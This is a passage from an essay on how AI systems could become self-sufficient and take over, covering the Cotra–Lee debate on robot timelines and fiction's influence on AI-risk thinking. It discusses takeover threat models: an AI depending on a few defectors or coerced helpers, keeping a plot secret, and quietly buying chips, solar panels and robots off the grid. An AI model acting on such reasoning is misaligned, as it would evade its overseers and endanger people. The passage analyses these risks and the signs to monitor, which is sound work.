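Cotra's definition of self-sufficiency sets a single threshold, but machines would take over human work gradually. In a later post for her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, she described three stages of this process. Today, any major industry would produce nothing without people. An industry reaches adequacy when machines alone can produce anything at all. It reaches parity when removing the AI systems would reduce output more than removing the people would. It reaches supremacy when removing the people would increase output, as in chess, where a person can now only slow a computer down.

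The table gives an example with invented numbers, for an industry that produces 100 units a year when people and AI work together.

| Stage | Output without people | Output without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Before adequacy | 0 | 70 |
| Adequacy | 5 | 40 |
| Parity | 50 | 40 |
| Supremacy | 110 | 10 |

Adequacy would not be enough for machines to survive alone. Suppose that, with people's help, an industry builds new equipment each year equal to 30% of its stock, while 10% wears out. If everyone died, it could lose up to two-thirds of its output and still replace what wore out. At adequacy, with 5% of its output left, it would build 1.5% a year and lose 10%, so its stock would halve in about eight years. The machines could still use those years to improve.

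Cotra applies the stages to AI research and to AI production, which covers chips, factories, power plants and everything else needed to make and run AI systems. She thought research was very close to adequacy, though she expected that current AI agents left alone would get stuck within weeks. Research parity might follow a couple of years after adequacy, and research supremacy within another year. She argued that the resulting systems would learn new skills from far less data, so reaching the same stages in production would mainly require installing AI in enough places and building enough robots for it to control. She expected that by the time of production supremacy, every country would rely on a fully automated military and AI systems could easily take over the world.

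### Ten years or fifty

Lee disputes that the physical work will follow so easily. He and Cotra agree on what self-sufficient AI would mean, but Cotra thinks it will more likely than not arrive within ten years, and had said in her January post that it might happen within five. Lee gives it less than a 10% chance within 20 years. His median estimate is 50 years, and he gives a 10 to 20% chance that it never happens.

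Part of this gap comes from when they start counting. Lee expects that once a robot has all the abilities of a human body, it will take 10 to 20 years to get from that prototype to 100 million or a billion cheap, repairable ones. When Cotra asked whether he would extrapolate the trend if everyone agreed that the robots were good enough and production doubled every year, he accepted that manufacturing growth is fairly predictable once it has started. If yearly production doubled from the 16,000 humanoids of 2025, the total would pass 100 million in about 12 years, which is within Lee's range. Those 12 years may already have begun if Cotra is right that today's humanoids mainly need better software, but Lee's doubts about hands and durability imply that they have not.

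His caution comes from reporting on earlier robots. Six years before the debate, he wrote that Starship's wheeled robots, which deliver lunch, seemed about to appear everywhere. They worked well and needed no breakthrough. The company has grown a great deal since, but its robots are still not everywhere, and he suspects the reason is maintenance and thin profits. He also recalled that ten years ago Waymo's self-driving software already handled 99% of cases correctly, and people were trying to work out when it would reach 99.99%. Nobody could predict how long that hundredfold cut in the failure rate would take.

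These cases are good evidence of how long a working robot takes to become profitable. They would be less relevant to machines that were already alone, which wouldn't need to make a profit. But under Cotra's definition the robots have to be in place before people disappear, so somebody has to find them worth buying while human workers are still available. Cotra replies that the AI industry adopts technology quickly and faces less regulation than businesses that serve the public. This argument is more convincing for a chip plant than for a copper mine or a power grid.

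They also disagree about intelligence. Cotra assumes that AI will become much more capable in general and might discover new kinds of technology. Lee expects superintelligent systems to take longer to find anything radically new. If Cotra is right about this, the slow progress of delivery robots is weak evidence about the next ten years, because people designed and improved those robots.

### From millions of workers to thousands

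The number of people an AI still needs may matter long before it falls to zero. Cotra asked Lee about a weaker milestone, in which a thousand people with no special skills, wearing cameras and earpieces, do whatever physical work the AI tells them to. Lee thought an AI could direct a whole society this way a decade or more before robots could do everything, if people put up with it, and he hoped they would not. But he thought it would take tens of millions of people, because a thousand could not be everywhere the work has to be done, such as at a mine in Chile or up a telephone pole.

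Cotra thinks that how a takeover could happen depends on whether an AI needs a million people or a thousand. An AI that needs only thousands could rely on a small number of defectors or people it had coerced. It would not need any government's cooperation, and it could survive the death of nearly everyone else.

A small number of helpers could also keep a plot secret. If each person who knows of it has a one in 1,000 chance of exposing it, independently of the others, the chance that nobody does is 0.999ⁿ for *n* people. For 100 people it is 90%, for 1,000 it is 37%, and for 10,000 it is about one in 22,000. An AI that needed millions of helpers would therefore have to rule openly, as Colossus did, or keep nearly all of them ignorant of the plot.

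If 30 million people sustain AI systems today, in line with the debaters' guess of tens of millions, getting down to 1,000 would take about 15 halvings. That would take 15 years if the number halved every year, or ten years if it halved every eight months. The last halvings could well be the slowest, since the remaining jobs would be the ones nobody had managed to automate. If Lee is right that robots will do 99% of many jobs, the number would fall by a factor of 100, or between six and seven halvings, and then stay at several hundred thousand for a long time.

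### What each side is watching

Cotra wants someone to map every step of AI production, count the people each step needs, and repeat the count as automation spreads. She would also track the quality of robot hands and the number of humanoid robots made each year, and would want to know whether a great hand could be built for $100 million or whether nobody knows how. Google DeepMind has shown robots that cope with slight changes to their surroundings. If this kind of general skill did not improve over the next few years, she would expect self-sufficiency through robots to take longer.

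Lee would watch how many humanoids companies make, what they can do, what they cost and how easily they can be repaired. He regards humanoids as an early warning because a company would buy them mainly to take over the odd jobs people still do around specialised machines. A boom in fixed robot arms and driverless lorries with few humanoids would suggest to him that people were still essential. Cotra would count the same boom as progress towards self-sufficiency if it reduced the number of people in the supply chain.

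Neither needs the humanoids to be very good. Lee said he would be proved wrong if the number of cheap, reliable humanoids with poor hands rose rapidly, because people could redesign the world's machines with bigger knobs. The new Chinese plants that can each make 10,000 humanoids a year are a small step in that direction, but their capacity doesn't indicate how long the robots last or what repairs cost.

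Cotra wrote in her January post that if a present-day model tried to take over, it would try to become more self-sufficient, and that people could also watch the AI systems themselves for signs of this. Judging by the scavenging scenario, such signs could include an AI acquiring its own solar panels, spare chips and remote-controlled robots, or paying people to assemble them somewhere off the grid. These purchases would be far smaller than a chip plant, so a company that was not looking for them could easily miss them.

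## How the fiction influenced the technical debate

Karnofsky's scenario, in which AI systems take control while people go on working for them, resembles the one in *Colossus*. The resemblance doesn't show that he took the idea from Jones, since he could have reached it independently. A researcher naming a story is stronger evidence of influence, and several of the field's founders did so.

### Researchers who named their stories

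In a lecture around 1951, Alan Turing predicted that machines would at some stage take control, as in Butler's *Erewhon*. In another talk that year, quoted in *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?* (Wilks, 2019), he considered keeping machines subservient by "turning off the power at strategic moments", but thought people would still feel greatly humbled.

I. J. Good, a mathematician who had broken codes with Turing during the war, gave fiction more explicit credit. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), he defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that could far surpass any person, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. The first ultraintelligent machine would therefore be the last invention people needed to make, provided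 it was docile enough to tell people how to control it. Good found it curious that this point came up so seldom outside science fiction, and added that science fiction is sometimes worth taking seriously.

He then took an objection from a story in which a machine refuses to design a better one because it doesn't want to lose its job. Good replied that such a machine could still improve itself gradually by acquiring new equipment. (He didn't stop there to ask who would make the equipment.)

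Good credited fiction with a warning, but that does not mean he got his theory from it. He had already described the "explosion" six years earlier in a lecture for IBM, *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (Good, 1959), and thought it might end in utopia or in human extermination. He also influenced fiction as an adviser to Stanley Kubrick on *2001: A Space Odyssey*.

### The wish for £200

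Wiener, in *God and Golem, Inc.* (1964), relied on stories more than Turing or Good did. His main example was W. W. Jacobs's "The Monkey's Paw", in which a couple use a magic charm to wish for £200. A man from their son's employer then tells them that their son has died in a factory accident, and offers them £200. Wiener argued that magic grants what people ask for, not what they should have asked for, and he expected learning machines to be just as literal. A machine programmed to win a war game would pursue victory even if that exterminated its own side, unless the definition of victory ruled this out.

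The argument doesn't depend on the story. People usually get what they want by checking partial results and correcting course, which they can't do if nobody can inspect a machine's work until it has finished. Wiener wrote that he would hate to ride in the first self-steering car unless it had a handle for taking over. The science writer Samuel Arbesman reads this part of the book as an early discussion of AI alignment, the problem of making AI do what people intend.

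Wiener also believed that machines could reproduce, and here he drew on electrical engineering. His method copies a machine's behaviour without opening it up. An engineer feeds random electrical noise into the unknown machine and into a simple device of known design, multiplies the two outputs together and averages the product over time. The engineer then repeats this with a whole set of standard devices. If *y* is the machine's output and *d*ₖ is the output of device *k*, then

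*y* ≈ *c*₁*d*₁ + *c*₂*d*₂ + … where *c*ₖ = average of (*y* × *d*ₖ)

The standard devices, combined in the proportions *c*ₖ, respond to any signal much as the original does. Wiener pointed out that the measurements could set the dials automatically. The copy can itself be copied, and because copying is never quite accurate, errors can pass from one generation to the next.

Wiener's method reproduces what a machine does with signals, but the standard devices it uses must already exist, as the floating parts did in von Neumann's model. Fiction helped Wiener think about controlling machines, but he didn't use it to consider where their parts would come from. He cited *R.U.R.* for its efficient servants who never talk back, and left out the lost formula for making robots and the robots' failure to make more of themselves.

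### Novelists at NASA, and a novel from NASA

Robert Frosch, the head of NASA, promoted self-copying machines. In a September 1979 speech quoted by Freitas and Merkle, he said the idea had appeared in fiction long before anyone proved it possible. But he credited the plan he was describing, a machine that would use sunlight and local materials to build a replica of itself, to the physicist Freeman Dyson.

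The following June, 23 people, including the science fiction writers Larry Niven and Jerry Pournelle, met near Monterey, California, to suggest goals for the NASA summer study. The mission that seems to have excited the group most was a factory of perhaps 100 tonnes that could make more factories. Frosch had already proposed landing 100 tons of self-copying machinery on the Moon in his speech nine months earlier, so the idea for NASA's lunar factory did not start with the two novelists. The study that produced the design had 65 participants, none of them science fiction writers.

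The influence of the technical work on fiction is better documented. James P. Hogan's novel *Code of the Lifemaker* appeared in 1983, a year after NASA published the study. In its prologue, aliens send out robotic factory ships to prepare distant worlds for settlement. Radiation from a supernova damages one ship, which drifts for about 100,000 years before landing on Saturn's moon Titan. Because its database is damaged, it produces imperfect copies, which evolve into an ecology of machines. Some are intelligent and worship the unknown being who made them.

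Freitas and Merkle write that the NASA study directly inspired the novel. Freitas edited the study, so he had an interest in its influence, but the dates and subject fit the claim. Hogan discussed the self-replicating factories in Prometheus' 1995 interview *A Sure Bet* without mentioning NASA. He did name two AI researchers who had helped him: Hans Moravec, who advised him on the sequel, and Marvin Minsky, who helped with another novel and appears in it as himself. According to a report cited by Freitas and Merkle, Moravec has also predicted that by 2040 robots will be able to design and build factories that make improved versions of themselves.

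Even Hogan's runaway evolution had a basis in the study. Taylor and Dorin recount in *More Recent Developments* that the NASA team thought a machine able to reproduce in a largely unstructured environment would probably need some ability to reprogram itself, and feared it might get out of control. In Hogan's story, the evolution starts with accidental damage to a factory instead. A checksum of the kind Freitas and Merkle later recommended would probably have stopped that factory before it built anything.

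The evidence for other links is much weaker. Freitas and Merkle guess that Dick had read von Neumann on self-reproduction, because Dick had written about von Neumann's game theory. From 1973 to 1976, Japan's trade ministry funded a study of a factory in which ten people would do the work of about 750. Its goals included expansion, self-diagnosis and self-reproduction. This resembles *Autofac*, but the simplest explanation is that the ministry wanted to save labour.

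### Robots and films

Some critics think that fiction has done more harm than good by focusing attention on robot armies that hate humanity and fight it openly. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord calls it a misconception, driven by Hollywood and the media, that an AI would need robots to seize control. Without robots it could produce only words, pictures and sounds, but he argues that these would be enough. Hitler, Stalin and Genghis Khan gained power by persuading millions of people to fight for them, and an AI that could entice or coerce people could do the same.

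Ord is right about how control could begin, though an AI that killed its human workers would still need robots or something equivalent to replace them. His complaint about fiction fits films better than the stories of the 1950s and 60s. Asimov's Machines, Colossus and Clarke's telephone network have no robot bodies, and only AM is driven by hatred. Wiener's literal-minded machine could also do harm without hatred.

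Many people seem to confuse AI with robots. *"Scary Robots"* (Cave, Coughlan and Dihal, 2019) surveyed a representative sample of the British public and found that 25% thought AI meant robots. The figure has probably fallen since chatbots became common. The survey didn't test whether films caused the confusion, and factory arms and robot vacuum cleaners could have contributed too.

Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter came closer to measuring an effect in *Does Science Fiction Affect Political Fact?* (2018). They surveyed Americans about weapons that choose their own targets and found that people who had watched more films about frightening armed AI were more opposed to such weapons. This association doesn't show whether the films changed people's minds or people who already worried about the subject chose to watch them. A study that assigned people at random to watch a film, then questioned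 them again months later, would give a clearer answer.

At least one film reportedly affected a powerful viewer. In 2023 Bruce Reed, the White House deputy chief of staff, told the Associated Press that President Biden had found plenty more to worry about in AI after watching *Mission: Impossible – Dead Reckoning Part One*. Biden signed an executive order on AI a few months later, though he was already concerned and the order was already in preparation. The film's AI falsifies data and works through human agents rather than a robot army, much as Ord would expect.

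### Why a story is not evidence

In a 2007 essay, *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence*, Yudkowsky objected to people who begin a discussion of AI with *The Terminator* or *The Matrix*. They treat the plot as if it were a case from history, though few of them believe the films are true. Even those who reject the plot often start from it and adjust their views too little. Yudkowsky argued that a story can't serve as a forecast because its author has to show one outcome in convincing detail, whereas a forecaster can give an outcome a 30% chance and admit to not knowing about the rest.

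Added detail makes a story feel more likely, even though it makes the story less likely. If a plot depends on ten independent events, each with an 80% chance, the chance that all ten happen is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. The same objection applies to *AI 2027*, which also tells a story with specific months and events. *AI 2027* partly answers it with published estimates of when each capability might arrive, which readers can assess separately from the plot.

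Bayes' rule, the standard formula for changing a belief in the light of evidence, shows what a story could add:

odds afterwards = odds before × (chance of the story if the claim is true ÷ chance of the story if it is false)

Writers choose exciting plots, and machine rebellions are exciting whether or not they could happen. Writers are therefore about equally likely to tell such stories in either case, so the stories are almost no evidence about whether a rebellion could happen. Someone who put the odds of an AI takeover at 1 to 9 before watching *The Terminator* should still put them at 1 to 9 afterwards.

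The same formula applies when people dismiss AI risk because it sounds like science fiction. If the existence of a story doesn't raise the odds of what it describes, it doesn't lower them either. A belief's resemblance to fiction can still be a fair reason to ask where it came from. If a thousand people fear the same kind of robot uprising because they watched the same film, their agreement is little evidence that it will happen. But that is a reason to ignore the agreement and examine the arguments. Wiener made a similar point when critics rejected his comparison between machines and living things. He thought dismissing an analogy without proof was as dangerous as asserting one on too little evidence.

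Atomic weapons are the best-known case of a danger that appeared in fiction first. H. G. Wells described atomic bombs in *The World Set Free* (1914), using ideas from a popular book on radium by the chemist Frederick Soddy. The physicist Leo Szilard read the novel in 1932 and thought of the nuclear chain reaction a year later. He later said he had known what it would mean because he had read Wells, and he assigned a patent to the British Admiralty to keep it secret. The novel influenced what Szilard did with his discovery, but Wells's bombs, which go on exploding for days, would not have helped anyone design a real one. Writers of the same period also predicted many dangers that never became real, such as death rays and Martian invasions.

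### Who thought of it first

Defenders of science fiction argue that its writers considered the practical problems of machine populations before engineers did, and the dates often support this. Taylor and Dorin describe several early examples in *Robot Evolution and the Fate of Humanity*, a chapter of their history. In E. M. Forster's "The Machine Stops" (1909), a "mending apparatus" repairs the worldwide machine that keeps people alive underground, until the apparatus itself breaks down. In Joseph Kelleam's "Rust" (1939), robots that have outlived humanity try and fail to build more of their kind before they corrode.

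| Problem | In fiction | In technical work |
|---|---|---|
| Repair equipment that breaks down | Forster, 1909 | Von Neumann's work on unreliable components, 1950s |
| Robots with no description to build from | Čapek, 1920 | Von Neumann's theory, 1948 |
| A factory that grows from a small seed | Dick, 1955 | Zuse's lecture, 1957 |
| A population limited by its scarcest material | Dneprov, 1958 | NASA's lunar factory study, 1980 |

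Scientists sometimes had an idea before fiction writers did, however. In 1929 the British scientist J. D. Bernal imagined hollow globes in space, each housing 20,000 or 30,000 people, that would build further globes. Taylor and Dorin note that he expected the globes to compete for sunlight and for material from asteroids and meteors. This was nearly thirty years before Dneprov's crabs fought over ingots, although Bernal's globes had human crews.

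A story that described an idea first did not necessarily help the engineers who worked on it later. Forster acknowledged Butler's influence, and the RepRap group quoted Butler on clover, but there is no sign that von Neumann needed Čapek or that Zuse had read Dick. The engineers could have done the same work without these stories.

The stories can expose a missing step in a plan. An engineer who read Kelleam's "Rust" might ask whether a robot population could replace its members before they corroded. To answer that, the engineer would need the corrosion rate and the time it takes to build a robot, which Kelleam didn't have to work out to make his robots fail.
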